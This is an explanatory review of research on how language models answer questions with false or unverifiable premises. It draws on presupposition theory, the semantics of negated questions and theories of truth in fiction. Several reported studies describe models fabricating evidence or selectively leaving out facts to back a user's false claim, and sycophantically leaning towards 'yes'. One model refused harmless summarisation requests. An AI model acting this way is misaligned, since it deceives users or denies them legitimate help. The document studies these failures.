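# How fictional framing and negation change language models' answers to questions with false or unverifiable premises

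## What counts as a right answer when a premise is false

A language model is a program that answers questions by repeatedly predicting the next small piece of text. Many of the questions people ask it assume something. For example, "When did Napoleon's telephone ring?" assumes that Napoleon owned a telephone. Such an assumption is called a premise, or in linguistics a presupposition. A false premise contradicts known facts, while an unverifiable premise is one that the available evidence, or a given text, cannot settle. Premise-checking means testing a question's premises before answering it.

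It is hard to tell from a model's answers whether it checks premises, partly because the right answer depends on the wording around the question. A fictional frame is wording that places a question or its content inside an invented story or world. A negated wording is the same question with "not" or an equivalent added. For example, the question "Did Napoleon's telephone ring on the morning of Waterloo?" has a false premise, because the battle took place in 1815 and Alexander Graham Bell patented the telephone in 1876. The versions with a fictional frame refer to a short story in which Napoleon has a telephone and it rings at dawn on the day of the battle.

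| Version | Question | Defensible answer | A bare "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Did Napoleon's telephone ring on the morning of Waterloo? | "Napoleon had no telephone." | Arguably correct, but lets the telephone pass |
| In a story | In the story, did Napoleon's telephone ring on the morning of Waterloo? | "Yes." | Wrong |
| Negated | Did Napoleon's telephone not ring on the morning of Waterloo? | "Napoleon had no telephone." | Ambiguous, and lets the telephone pass |
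| In a story and negated | In the story, did Napoleon's telephone not ring on the morning of Waterloo? | "It did ring." | Ambiguous, and wrong on its likelier reading |

The words "in the story" make the second and fourth versions in-story questions, which are about what is true in the story. A prompt can include the whole telephone story and still end with a question about whether any of it happened. That is a real-world question, one about what is true in fact, so the right answer is the same as for the plain version.

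The unverifiable question "Did Cleopatra sneeze on her tenth birthday?" has one defensible answer, "nobody knows", and adding "not" doesn't change it. If a story mentions the sneeze, the in-story answer is that she did. If the story leaves it out, the answer is "the story doesn't mention it". Replying "nobody knows" or "the story doesn't mention it" is abstention, which means openly declining to answer. A bare "no" is worse here than it was for Napoleon, because it makes a claim about a day of which no record survives. The sneeze is not yet a premise of this question, because the question asks whether it happened. It becomes one in "Did Cleopatra's sneeze on her tenth birthday startle her tutor?", and the honest reply is still that nobody knows whether she sneezed.

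### Why a premise survives "not"

Linguists use the term "triggers" for words and constructions that carry premises into a sentence. In *Which Linguist Invented the Lightbulb?*, Kim, Pavlick and colleagues (2021) worked with six that are common in real questions: question words, the definite article, verbs such as "discover" that imply the truth of what follows them, the possessive 's, time expressions such as "when" and "while", and counterfactual "if". The possessive in "Napoleon's telephone" implies that Napoleon had a telephone. "When did it ring?" adds the premise that it rang.

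The usual test for a premise is to negate the sentence and see which implications remain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Presupposition* (2011) illustrates this with "It's the knave that stole the tarts." Anyone who sincerely says this accepts that there is a knave, that somebody stole the tarts, and that the knave did something illegal. The negation, "It isn't the knave that stole the tarts," no longer implies that the knave did something illegal, so that was an ordinary consequence of the statement. It still implies that there is a knave and that somebody stole the tarts, as does the question "Is it the knave that stole the tarts?" Linguists call this survival projection. It weakens under verbs of belief. For example, "The king thinks it's the knave that stole the tarts" leaves more room for the possibility that nobody stole anything.

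Under one standard definition, a statement S presupposes P if P is true whenever S is true and also whenever not-S is true. If P is false, then neither S nor not-S can be true. If "not" only swaps true and false, S cannot be false either, because not-S would then be true. So S has no truth value. Anyone who insists that every statement is either true or false must therefore reject this definition for ordinary premises or argue that "not" does more than swap true and false.

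In conversation, people often accept a premise that is new to them. If a speaker mentions "Fred's sister" to someone who didn't know Fred had one, the listener can just assume that he does. This is called accommodation, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it works best when the new information is neither contentious nor remarkable. Readers of a story can accommodate almost any premise, but a listener who answers a real-world question about Napoleon's telephone with a time of day has accommodated a premise they should have challenged.

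### The king of France

Philosophers have argued for more than a century about whether a sentence with a false premise is false or has something else wrong with it. One example is "The present king of France is bald", since France has no king. Russell (1905), in *On Denoting*, pointed out that the king of France would not appear on a list of all bald things or on a list of all things that are not bald, although either "he is bald" or "he is not bald" ought to be true.

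Russell's solution was to break up the phrase "the king of France". On this analysis the sentence means that one and only one entity is now king of France, and that this entity is bald. Writing K for "is now king of France" and B for "is bald":

∃x (Kx ∧ ∀y (Ky → y = x) ∧ Bx)

No entity satisfies the first clause, so the sentence is plainly false. The negated sentence can then mean two things, depending on where "not" goes:

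∃x (Kx ∧ ∀y (Ky → y = x) ∧ ¬Bx)

¬∃x (Kx ∧ ∀y (Ky → y = x) ∧ Bx)

The upper formula means that there is a king of France who has hair, which is false, while the lower one means that there is no bald king of France, which is true. "Napoleon's telephone did not ring at Waterloo" has the same two readings. It is false if it means that he had a telephone there and it stayed silent, and true if it means only that no telephone of his rang. A bare "no" to the plain question is correct on the second reading.

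P. F. Strawson rejected this in 1950. As Cohen (2008) explains the argument in *Strawson*, a speaker who makes a statement of this sort picks something out and then says something about it. If there is nothing to pick out, the speaker cannot take the second step. The sentence is still meaningful, but using it today produces a statement that is neither true nor false. The speaker presupposes that a king exists, whereas Russell had treated this as part of what the speaker asserts. Adding "not" does not change the result, because the negated sentence also presupposes a king.

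Cohen thinks these truth-value gaps are the main weakness of Strawson's view, and that Strawson relies too heavily on words such as "present", whose reference changes with the occasion of use. Russell made the same complaint, arguing that Strawson's argument fails once "in 1905" replaces "present". That reply seems to me inadequate for the Napoleon question, which specifies the person and the day but is still awkward to answer with a flat "no".

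According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Strawson conceded in 1964 that it is natural enough to call "The exhibition was visited yesterday by the king of France" false. He explained that this sentence is about the exhibition, so it can be false even though there is no king, whereas "The king of France is bald" is about the king. The same distinction affects questions about Napoleon at Waterloo. "No" sounds evasive as an answer to "Did Napoleon's telephone ring?", which is about the telephone. It sounds much better as an answer to "Did Napoleon take a call on his telephone that morning?", which is about Napoleon, although the premise is equally false. Anyone who writes test questions for a model can therefore make a bare "no" seem more or less acceptable by rearranging the sentence.

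The dispute is still open. *Presuppositions, negation, and existence* (2006) notes that the bald and not-bald sentences seem to contradict each other, yet people are not inclined to call either one true. Raclavský (2025), in *Two Cases of Deduction with Non-referring Descriptions*, criticizes many logic textbooks for merely repeating Russell's analysis and works out formal rules for Strawson's kind of reasoning. The two sides agree more on how to judge answers than the dispute suggests. On either view, "yes" is not a right answer to the plain Napoleon question, and "Napoleon had no telephone" is a good one. "No" is right for Russell but beside the point for the early Strawson.

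### Failed premises in ordinary searches

Failed premises also turn up in everyday searches. Kim and colleagues studied Natural Questions, a collection of questions typed into Google, each paired with a Wikipedia page. About half of the questions have no answer on their page. Two of the researchers examined 100 randomly chosen unanswerable questions built on words such as "who" or "when", and both agreed that an unverifiable premise explained the failure in 30 of them. Questions of this form make up about 69% of the set they sampled from, so the paper estimates that roughly 21% of all unanswerable questions have an unverifiable premise. The estimate may be low because it counts no failed premises among yes/no questions. Agreement between the two annotators was only moderate (a kappa of 0.586, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

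In this study, a premise is "unverifiable" if the paired Wikipedia page did not support it, whether the premise is false or the page did not settle it. One searcher wanted the stock symbol for Mars candy, but Mars is not publicly traded, so the premise is false. Another wanted to know where to buy a Japanese dwarf flying squirrel, and the page did not settle whether people can buy one. Question words triggered 19 of the 30 unverifiable premises, the word "the" triggered 10, and a verb like "discover" triggered one.

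Search engines of the time tended to answer as if a false premise were true. In January 2021 Google answered "Which linguist invented the lightbulb?" with Thomas Edison, and Bing gave 1896 as the year in which Marie Curie discovered uranium. Kim and colleagues asked five raters to compare, in pairs, four kinds of reply to 100 questions with failed premises. The raters preferred replies that named the unverified premise to a plain "This question is unanswerable" and to a reply padded with a random sentence on the topic, so length alone does not explain the result. Five raters recruited inside Google are a small sample, and the researchers wrote the premise-naming replies themselves, but the preference fits what both Russell and Strawson would accept as an answer.

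Roelofsen and Farkas (2014) point out that "yes" and "no" can respond to a statement or a yes/no question but not to an open question. For example, "Yes, Amy did" doesn't answer "Who left?" A model asked "When did Napoleon's telephone ring?" therefore has to supply a time, challenge the premise or abstain. If it were asked a yes/no question with the same premise, it could also answer "no".

### What "no" means after a question with "not"

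Adding "not" to an English question does not simply reverse the right answer. We can examine this separately from the telephone's existence by returning to the story, where the telephone is real and the only issue is whether it rang.

| Wording | "Yes" | "No" |
|---|---|---|
| Did it ring? | It rang | It did not ring |
| Didn't it ring? | It rang | It did not ring |
| Did it not ring? | Either | Either |
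| Is it false that it rang? | It did not ring | It rang, if the answer is taken literally |

The contrast between "didn't it" and "did it not" comes from Goodhue and Wagner's *Intonation, yes and no*. At least in American English, answering "yes" to "Isn't Jane coming?" means that she is coming and answering "no" means that she isn't, just as with "Is Jane coming?" But a speaker can answer "Is Jane not coming?" with "Yes, she is", "No, she is", "Yes, she isn't" or "No, she isn't". However, people sometimes understand "Is Jane not coming?" as "Isn't Jane coming?"

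Manfred Krifka's explanation, which Goodhue and Wagner discuss, is that "yes" and "no" work rather like the pronoun "that". Each refers back to a statement in the earlier sentence; "yes" asserts that statement and "no" asserts its opposite. "Did it ring?" contains only one such statement, that it rang, but "Did it not ring?" contains two, that it rang and that it did not. Answering "no" to the second question therefore means that it did not ring if "no" refers to "it rang", and that it rang if "no" refers to "it did not ring". Rival accounts place the ambiguity in the grammar of the sentence, and Goodhue and Wagner suspect that the correct theory will combine elements of several accounts.

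The same idea makes the answer to "Is it false that it rang?" less clear-cut than the table implies. Taken literally, "no" means that the telephone rang, but a hurried speaker could be answering the embedded statement "it rang" and mean that it didn't. If the question is about the real Napoleon, Russell would answer "yes", since it is false that any such telephone rang. Strawson could not answer "yes" on his 1950 view, because the statement would have no truth value and so would not be false.

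People prefer some of these answers to others. In Goodhue and Wagner's first experiment, speakers of North American English read short office scenes, spoke a scripted reply aloud and rated how natural it was from 1 to 5. After "Are you not coming to the presentation?", "Yes, I'm coming" and "No, I'm coming" were about equally acceptable. For the negative answer, "no" was rated more natural than "yes", which had a median rating of 3. These ratings count against part of Krifka's account, which predicts that "no" with a positive meaning should be the least natural reply. For another group, the reply to "You're not coming to the presentation?" was a single word, and both "yeah" and "no" became less natural as ways of saying "I am coming". So "no" on its own after "Did it not ring?" more likely means that it did not ring, which is also what "no" means after "Did it ring?"

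In speech, people who contradict what a question suggests often use a pitch that starts high, drops, and rises at the end. In a listening experiment, this pitch pattern made people more likely to interpret a lone "yes" or "no" as "I am coming". A model's written "no" has no pitch, so it stays ambiguous unless the model adds a clause.

Adding "not" to a yes/no question also hints that the answer may be negative. "Is Jane not coming?" is appropriate only when something in the situation suggests that she might not be. Asking whether the telephone did not ring therefore slightly suggests that it didn't. Yet on the standard view that Trinh summarises, the possible answers to a yes/no question are just a statement and its negation, with or without "not". If a model's answer changes when "not" is added, the model may be responding to the hint.

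### Four meanings of a model's "no"

A base model is trained only to continue text. Given a question, it may answer, or it may continue with another question, since lists of questions are also common in text. An instruction-tuned model is a base model that developers have trained further to follow requests and hold a conversation. Most people who use a chatbot are using this kind of model. The extra training can change both how readily and how politely a model says "no" or "I don't know".

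Parametric knowledge is what a model has stored from training in its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, as opposed to information given in the prompt. The two conflict in the story of Napoleon's telephone, because the telephone was invented decades after the battle but the prompt places one in the emperor's tent. A hallucination is a confident answer that neither the facts nor the given text supports. "It rang at six" is a hallucination if the question is asked without the story, but it is correct if the story gives that hour.

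A no-answer, meaning a bare "no", can have four causes. The model may be denying the statement, as when a story says the telephone stayed silent all morning and the model answers that it did not ring. It may be rejecting the premise, as in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example "Certainly not: there is no knave here", but without giving the explanation. It may be using "no" to mean "I don't know", as one might suspect when a model says that Cleopatra did not sneeze. Finally, the answer may reflect only the model's training or the layout of the prompt, either of which can make "no" more likely whatever the question. A model that answers "no" more often than the facts or its own knowledge warrant has a negative bias.

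A program that prints "no" to every question can score two out of four on the versions in the first table without reading them. A lenient marker, who accepts "no" whenever it can naturally mean that nothing rang, passes it on both real-world questions and fails it on both in-story ones. A marker who assumes that "not" reverses the expected word passes it on the plain real-world question and the negated in-story one. Only a marker who requires the answers to mention the missing telephone in the real world and the ringing one in the story gives it zero.

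Researchers can also detect such a program with a matched control question whose premise is true. For example, "Did Napoleon's artillery fire on the day of Waterloo?" has the same possessive and the same battle, and the answer is yes.

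## How models answer plain questions with false premises

To answer "When did Napoleon's telephone ring?" well, a model has to identify the premise that Napoleon had a telephone, recall when Bell patented the device, infer that Napoleon had died by then, and state this in its answer. It doesn't have to take these steps one at a time, but if any of them fails, it will leave the premise unchallenged. Researchers have tested models on many such questions without fictional framing or added negation. Their results show how often models fail to challenge a false premise and, in some cases, which step failed.

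### How often false premises get through

Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026), in *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, tested six models from 2025: GPT-OSS 20B, GPT-5 Mini, two sizes of Qwen 3, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model can write out intermediate reasoning steps before it answers, or answer with little or no reasoning. The researchers collected about 13,000 claims about health, science and general knowledge, including the false claim that the Great Sphinx is east of the Nile, and made five requests from each claim. GPT-OSS 20B also judged whether each reply agreed with the claim, disagreed or stayed neutral, and its judgments closely matched those of human annotators.

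| Wording | What the user writes about the Sphinx | False claims the six reasoning models left unchallenged |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Asks whether it is east of the Nile | 15–21% |
| Mild | Has heard that it is, and wants to know more | 21–31% |
| Firm | Calls this widely accepted, and wants more evidence | 24–37% |
| Writing request | Wants help with an article confirming it | 30–50% |
| Writing demand | Orders a report confirming it | 37–70% |

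Averaged over the five wordings, the reasoning models failed to challenge 26 to 42% of the false claims. Without the neutral questions, which presuppose nothing, the range is about 29 to 47%. Reasoning raised overall accuracy by 2 to 11 percentage points, partly because the models disagreed more often in general. It raised the smaller Qwen 3 model's accuracy on false claims from 55% to 67% but lowered its accuracy on true ones from 77% to 70%.

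Stronger wording made the models agree more with true claims too. GPT-OSS 20B with reasoning was right about 64% of true claims in the neutral wording and 81% in the strongest, while its accuracy on false claims fell from 79% to 30%. If a model checked each claim against what it learned in training, the user's confidence should affect its answers much less. However, the two strongest wordings also change the task by asking for an article or report that supports the claim, and a model may write one because the user told it to.

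The failure rate also varies widely between models of similar size. In *Confidently Wrong, Silently So*, Pandey, Pandey and Raghu (2026) audited the model of about 3 billion parameters that Apple lets outside developers use on its devices. On 110 questions with false premises, such as those asking about a property of something that doesn't exist, the model gave a confident, invented answer 69.1% of the time. Three other small models did so on 7 to 26% of the same questions. Apple's model also wrongly declined only one (0.7%) of 150 control questions that had good answers, so its successes on the other 31% of false-premise questions don't come from a general habit of declining.

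Two details of the audit make the 69.1% less certain. The grading program looked for fixed patterns of refusal or correction, so it could miss a correction that was worded unusually. Apple's model also ran on a laptop, while the others ran on a hosted service with different settings. Neither seems likely to explain a gap of more than 40 points. Apple's model also refused to summarise 18% of a set of harmless texts, while the other three refused none, so it can refuse requests but often refuses the wrong ones.

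These tests contain far more false premises than ordinary use does. In *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026) examined 100 questions from a public collection of chatbot conversations and found false premises in about 13% of them. This is a rough estimate because the sample is small. The researchers expect higher rates in fields such as medicine and law, where people often ask about things they don't know well.

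### Picking out the premise

A model could miss a false premise because of the grammar that carries it. Sieker, Lachenmaier and Zarrieß (2025), in *LLMs Struggle to Reject False Presuppositions when Misinformation Stakes are High*, tested this in German with seven types of wording that can carry a premise, including possessives, time clauses and verbs such as "regret" and "stop". Every prompt falsely placed a politician at another party's conference. The question in one prompt was whether the audience applauded after Lars Klingbeil, a Social Democrat, gave a speech at the Christian Democrats' conference. The researchers gave three models the same 1,104 prompts, repeating each prompt three times per model, and people read the replies.

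GPT-4o rejected the false premise in 84% of its replies, Llama-3-8B in 16% and Mistral-7B in 2%. (The paper's text gives 50% for Llama, but its table lists that as the share of replies that accepted the premise.) The type of trigger, meaning the construction that introduces the premise, did not significantly predict whether GPT-4o or Llama would accept or reject it once other factors were controlled for. This counts against the idea that the models fail because certain constructions make the premise harder to detect.

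The likelihood of the scene mattered more. GPT-4o rejected 94% of the premises when the politician was doing something odd at the rival conference, such as karaoke, but 74% when the activity was ordinary, such as a speech. It also rejected more premises when the two parties were far apart politically. The politician was at the wrong conference in every case, so a model that checked only for that would have rejected both kinds of premise equally often. GPT-4o seems to have relied partly on how strange the scene was.

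Programming requests show a similar pattern. *Refusing the Impossible* (Dasu, Kundu and Tan, 2026) tested 17 models on 270 requests that nobody can satisfy. Many of the requests name a package (ready-made code that programmers download) that nobody has published. The models wrote code with invented content in 54% of cases and refused in 31%. Most of the remaining replies helped legitimately, for example by correcting a misspelled name. The models accepted misspelled names of real packages only 14% of the time, but they accepted well-spelled names of nonexistent JavaScript packages 94% of the time. For example, 16 of the 17 models accepted a fictional package called "dotenv-vault-lite", and the largest of them supplied installation instructions and a security tip. An attacker can exploit this by publishing malicious code under a name that models tend to accept.

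The wording around the premise also mattered. Requests for an example to put in a company's internal documentation led to invented content 64% of the time, compared with 43 to 44% for requests from someone learning the language or asking a "quick question" (a gap of 21 percentage points, 95% interval 8 to 34). Each request appeared in only one wording, so the comparison is between different requests, but the ranking stayed the same after the researchers adjusted for the type of request. They explain the difference by saying that routine work sounds already approved, while a question leaves the matter open.

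Dasu and colleagues also wrote 91 control requests by slightly editing impossible requests so that a programmer could satisfy them. The 17 models wrongly refused a control request only once in 1,547 attempts, so, as with Apple's model, blanket caution cannot explain why they refused some impossible requests.

### Having the fact and not using it

A model that accepts that Napoleon had a telephone may lack the date of the telephone's invention, or it may have the date stored and fail to use it. The replies look the same, so researchers tell the two cases apart by also asking for the date directly.

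An early demonstration came from Yuan, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Whispers that Shake Foundations*. They asked Llama-2-13b-chat for facts and kept only those it got right, so it scored 100% on the direct questions by design. They then changed a detail in each fact and built questions that assumed the changed version, such as why Albert Einstein received the 1920 Nobel Prize in Physics, when he received the 1921 prize. The model's accuracy was 24.3% on 4,004 false-premise questions about films and 4.8% on a smaller set about prizes. A reply counted as correct only if it contained the true detail, so "Einstein did not win the 1920 prize" would have failed for not mentioning 1921. Accuracy on the film questions also ranged from 52% to under 1% across four question templates, so the average is a poor guide to accuracy on any particular wording.

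Lachenmaier, Sieker and Zarrieß (2025), in *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know*, checked the model's knowledge more carefully. They took four German parties' positions from an official voting guide and asked about each position in two direct forms, one with "yes" as the right answer and one with "no", three times each. They also asked loaded questions, such as whether voters had discovered that the Christian Democrats wanted to replace the euro with a German currency, which the party does not want.

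GPT-4o answered 76.5% of the direct questions correctly but rejected the false premise in only 38.1% of its replies to the loaded ones. For some positions, it got all six direct answers right, which is good evidence that it had learned the fact, since a model that always said "yes" would have scored three out of six. It rejected the false premise on all three attempts for only 52.7% of the loaded questions about those positions. Where it got at most one direct answer right, it accepted the premise on all three attempts for 85% of the loaded questions. Having learned the fact therefore helped a good deal, but it was often not enough for consistent rejection.

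A model cannot recall that a thing was never invented the way it can recall Einstein's prize, so it has to treat its lack of information as a reason for doubt. In *PhantomBench*, Jung and Gonen (2026) recombined parts of real names into more than 62,000 new ones, such as "entermolecule chemistry", and kept only those absent from a collection of over 3 billion documents. Six models gave made-up information 33.4% of the time when asked what one of these names meant, but 16.2% when asked whether the thing existed.

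Asking whether something exists removes the premise that it does, which probably explains some of the improvement. But none of these things exist, so a model that answered "no" to every existence question would get a perfect score. Jung and Gonen also found that the models that abstained most often on invented concepts tended to abstain relatively often on real ones, so they may be partly just more cautious in general, rather than better at recognizing invented concepts.

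Davide and Collovà (2026), in *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, tested Minerva-7B-Instruct, a model trained mainly on Italian and English text, on 25 facts and compared several ways of introducing the same falsehood. The model went along with the falsehood for 18 of the 25 facts when the prompt took it for granted, but for only 3 when the prompt stated it openly and then asked for the truth. The count was also 3 when the prompt attributed the falsehood to an invented source, 4 when the prompt appealed to a consensus and 1 when the prompt used a leading question. Minerva answered all 20 control prompts with true premises correctly.

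The experiment does not quite establish that presupposing a falsehood is far more effective than asserting it, because the question changed too. The paper describes the final question as identical across the five versions, but its example of a presupposed falsehood asks for the population of "London, capital of France". A model can answer that usefully without considering which city is the capital of France. The other versions ask for the fact that the prompt has got wrong. The gap between 18 and 3 therefore combines the effect of presupposing something with the effect of asking about something else. In ordinary conversation the two usually go together, since people rarely ask about things they take for granted.

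### What happens inside the model

The Minerva study also looked for the true answer inside the model. A language model processes text in layers, each of which updates a list of numbers for every word or piece of a word. Davide and Collovà used a Jacobian lens, which converts those numbers into scores for the words the model could produce. They counted the true answer as readable if it ranked in the top ten of a vocabulary of about 51,000 in at least one of the later layers.

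Minerva made 29 errors across all five versions. The true answer was readable in 25 of them, including all 18 where the prompt presupposed the falsehood, so in those 25 cases the model had not simply failed to store the fact. But a readable answer does not establish that the model recognized the error, because a prompt that mentions the capital of France might bring up "Paris" by association even if the model has not registered that "London" is wrong.

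For each of the 25 errors, the researchers then removed the pattern of numbers that corresponds to the false word and had the model answer again. Human annotators who did not know which treatment produced each reply judged that this corrected 11 of the 25 and made 3 worse. Removing a random pattern or the pattern for the true word corrected none. In those 11 cases, then, the pattern for the false word had prevented the model from giving the true one.

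Yuan and colleagues had found something similar in attention heads, the components that carry information from one word to another. They replaced the false detail in a question with a placeholder and recorded each head's activity. They then reran the original question, substituting the recorded activity of one head at a time, and measured how much the model's prediction of the true fact changed. A few heads, mostly in the first half of the network, had much more influence than the rest. These heads concentrated on neighbouring words and gave little weight to the link between the false detail and the subject of the question.

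Switching off five of these "false premise heads" around the false detail raised the smaller Llama-2-7b-chat's accuracy on film questions from 46.5% to 77.7%. Switching off randomly chosen heads instead gave an accuracy of 46.2%. Switching off 15 false premise heads raised the larger model's accuracy from 24.3% to 59.0%.

Both interventions weaken the false detail so that the model can answer from the stored fact. They are good evidence that the model had stored the fact and that the wording of the question interfered with retrieving it. They do not show that the model compared the false detail with the fact, because weakening the detail also reduces the conflict that a comparison would detect.

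The evidence is also less striking for questions people ask on their own initiative. For *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, Wagner (2026) took 1,000 questions from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five", half of them with false premises, and tried to use five models' internal numbers to tell the two halves apart. Wagner scored each method by how often it ranked a random false-premise question as more suspect than a random sound one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect method scores 1. Methods that used the internal numbers scored between 0.69 and 0.78. The models' confidence in their own answers scored between 0.49 and 0.58, close to guessing, and the number of words in each question scored 0.59.

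So the internals of these models contain some information about false premises that their confidence does not reflect, but far too little to reliably tell which questions have false premises. Minerva's facts were simple, with a single well-known answer, but when a Reddit user asks about an obscure point of physics, a model of this size may not have the relevant fact.

### Checking a premise on request

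If models accepted false premises only because they didn't consult facts they had, telling them to check should solve most of the problem. Wang and colleagues tested the checking step separately by giving models premises that people had already extracted from the questions and asking whether each was "true" or "false". The table shows results for models given no supporting documents. The general premises come from a database of facts, and the last row shows the score for always answering "false".

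| Model | Subject | False premises rejected | True premises accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | General facts | 92% | 74% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Cancer | 93% | 33% |
| Llama-3-8B | General facts | 96% | 23% |
| Llama-3-8B | Cancer | 97% | 22% |
| Always "false" | Either | 100% | 0% |

Llama's results are close to those of a program that has not read the premises, although the left-hand scores look excellent. Gemini distinguished true from false on general facts, but on cancer it also rejected two-thirds of the true premises. Web search did not help on the cancer questions, where Gemini then accepted 31% of the true premises. Some of these premises may be impossible to check, since one question in the set mentions a nephew's eye cancer. Wang and colleagues conclude that models tend to reject whatever they can't verify. If so, models often answer "false" when they don't know.

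In Wagner's tests, models' judgments of a question's premises depended heavily on the instruction and little on whether the premises were true. When asked directly whether the premises were sound, most of the models said yes for nearly every question. Qwen2.5-7B gave sound questions an average score of 0.93 and false-premise questions 0.84. But when told to check the premises and then answer, a model challenged sound and false premises alike, with a false-challenge rate of 57%. A later section covers ways to make such checks more selective.

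### Saying so

Models sometimes flag a problem with a request and then answer it anyway. In the programming study, 19% of the replies with invented content first warned that the package might not exist or that the task might be impossible, then supplied the code. This figure is approximate because the automated judge and human annotators agreed on this kind of label only about two-thirds of the time. Such warnings were more common among the models that invented the least. Dasu and colleagues suggest that models learn to recognize a bad request before they learn to refuse it.

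One reason may be a bias towards agreeing with the user. In the German party study, GPT-4o answered 89.5% of the direct questions correctly when the right answer was "yes", but only 63.6% when it was "no". Mistral-7B showed the same pattern, with 80.1% and 43.1%. Lachenmaier and colleagues compare this to how people avoid contradicting one another to save face. Other models and prompts produce the opposite bias, towards "no". A bias towards "yes" makes a false premise harder to reject, even for a model that has the relevant fact.

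Sathyanathan and colleagues read 240 cases in which one of two reasoning models, GPT-OSS 20B or the larger Qwen 3 model, supported a false claim. In 57% of them, the model expressed uncertainty in its written reasoning. In most of those, it then made small factual errors while gathering support for the claim and built on them until it reached a confident conclusion. In 43% of the 240 cases, the reasoning suggested that the model had used evidence selectively, for example by leaving out facts that contradicted the user. In about 12%, the model fabricated evidence, almost always when the user had asked for an article or report supporting the claim.

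## How a fictional frame changes the answer

If a story gives Napoleon a telephone, a model that objects to the telephone when answering a question about the story has made a mistake. To score such answers, researchers need a rule for deciding what is true in a story, including about things the text doesn't mention.

### What is true in a story

The best-known rule comes from the philosopher David Lewis, whose *Truth in Fiction* (1978) treats "in such-and-such fiction" as a phrase that changes what a sentence claims and that speakers often leave unsaid. For example, "Holmes lives in Baker Street" is false as a report about London's residents but true if the speaker means "in the Sherlock Holmes stories".

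Lewis defines truth in fiction using possible worlds, which are complete ways that things could have been. He considers all the worlds in which someone tells the story as known fact, and keeps only those that differ least from ours. A statement is true in the story if it is true in all of these worlds. In a second version, he instead keeps those that differ least from what the story's original community believed about the world. The condition "as known fact" reflects how storytelling normally works, with the storyteller purporting to tell the truth about things they know (Lewis, 1983, *Postscripts to "Truth in Fiction"*).

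The rule explains why so much of the real world carries over into a story. *Finding Flawed Fictions* (2025), which tests language models on plot holes, gives an example from the Sherlock Holmes stories. In the real London, Baker Street is closer to Paddington Station than to Waterloo Station. The stories never mention this, but it is true in them too, because they give no reason to imagine London laid out differently.

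The rule has three possible outcomes when applied to a question's premise. In the examples, the telephone story never mentions the telephone's colour.

| In the remaining worlds, the premise is | In-story question | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| True in all of them | When did Napoleon's telephone ring? | "At dawn." |
| False in all of them, because of the text | Why did the telephone stay silent all day? | "It rang at dawn." |
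| False in all of them, because of the real world | Why did the Battle of Waterloo take place in Spain? | "It took place in present-day Belgium." |
| True in some and false in others | Why did Napoleon choose a black telephone? | "The story doesn't say what colour it was." |

So a model should accept a false premise if the story makes it true, correct a premise that conflicts with the text or with whatever carries over into the story, and abstain if the story leaves the matter open. In the last row, neither "the telephone was black" nor "the telephone was not black" is true in the story, so a bare "no" to "Was the telephone black?" would be wrong.

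Some real-world facts don't hold in a story because the story contradicts them. If a telephone rings in a story set in 1815, Bell cannot have invented it, so the correct answer to "Who invented the telephone in the story?" is that the inventor isn't specified.

Philosophers disagree about how to decide what is true in a story, and this can change which answer counts as correct. In one Holmes story, the detective concludes that a Russell's viper climbed a rope to reach its victim, but Futility Closet's *Truth in Fiction* (2014) explains that a real Russell's viper could not have done so. Lewis answers that the story never quite says Holmes was right. If we compare the story with our world, Holmes was probably wrong, and "How did the viper climb the rope?" has a false premise. Lewis's second version relies on the beliefs of the story's first readers instead, so it could make the premise true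 if they believed that vipers climb ropes.

Another objection is that comparing stories with our world makes too much true in them. *Fictional Truth* points out that the number of hairs on Julius Caesar's head when he died would be true in the Holmes stories, since nothing in them conflicts with it. Friend defends a principle with the same consequence in *The Real Foundation of Fictional Worlds*. On this view, readers assume that everything true in the real world is also true in the story unless the work excludes it, and they draw on those truths to follow the plot. Reading tests usually count only what the document states. A model that fills a gap in a story with a real fact can therefore be wrong by the answer key even though it is right by Friend's principle, unless the prompt specifies which rule applies.

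*Finding Flawed Fictions* notes that no possible world fits a story that contradicts itself, so any statement counts as true in that story. Badura and Berto avoid this problem in *Truth in Fiction, Impossible Worlds, and Belief Revision* by adding impossible worlds to Lewis's theory.

### Four ways to bring in fiction

Researchers who study fiction and language models have made at least four different changes to prompts, and each has its own right answer.

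| What the prompt contains | Example | Right answer | What a wrong answer may mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| An invented story or document | The telephone story, then "When did it ring?" | "At dawn." | The model misread the text or fell back on parametric knowledge |
| An invented thing with no story | "Who built the Corvane telephone?" | "I know of no such telephone." | The model accepted the premise and guessed |
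| A published novel or film | "Who telephones Napoleon in *War and Peace*?" | "Nobody does." | The model doesn't know the book, or knows it and went along with the user |
| A character who answers | "Alice asks Bob, a weak student, who patented the telephone in 1876. Bob says:" | "Bell", unless the prompt wants Bob to fail | The model lost hold of a fact, or played Bob well |

A question about an invented story in the prompt tests reading comprehension, because the prompt contains the answer. A question about an invented thing, with no story supplied, tests whether the model notices that it has no information. A question about a published work of fiction tests what the model learned about that work in training, which can be as detailed as its knowledge of a real place. Asking the model to answer as a character tests whether the role makes it get facts wrong that it would otherwise state correctly.

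It also matters whether a fictional name is famous or new. *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2025) uses one set of claims that no model has seen and another drawn from published fiction, including words from the invented languages Dothraki and Na'vi, which many models probably met in training. Models can identify famous fictional things very well when asked. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026), researchers had a model complete the sentence "It is" with "real" or "fictional". On average, it gave famous fictional things a 0.002 probability of being real, compared with 0.994 for real things of the same types. If a model like this accepts a false premise about a famous fiction, it probably hasn't mistaken the fiction for fact.

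### Invented things with no story

In *Shared Imagination*, Zhou, Xiong and colleagues (2024) had language models write questions about made-up concepts and then had other models answer them. The 13 models, all from 2023 and 2024, came from the GPT, Claude, Mistral and Llama 3 families. Each wrote four-choice questions in 17 college subjects, presenting the concepts as real and marking one choice as correct. One question asked which celestial event heralds the return of a sage in the "Zorban faith". For half of the 8,840 questions, the model first wrote a textbook paragraph about its concept and based the question on it. The answering model never saw the paragraph.

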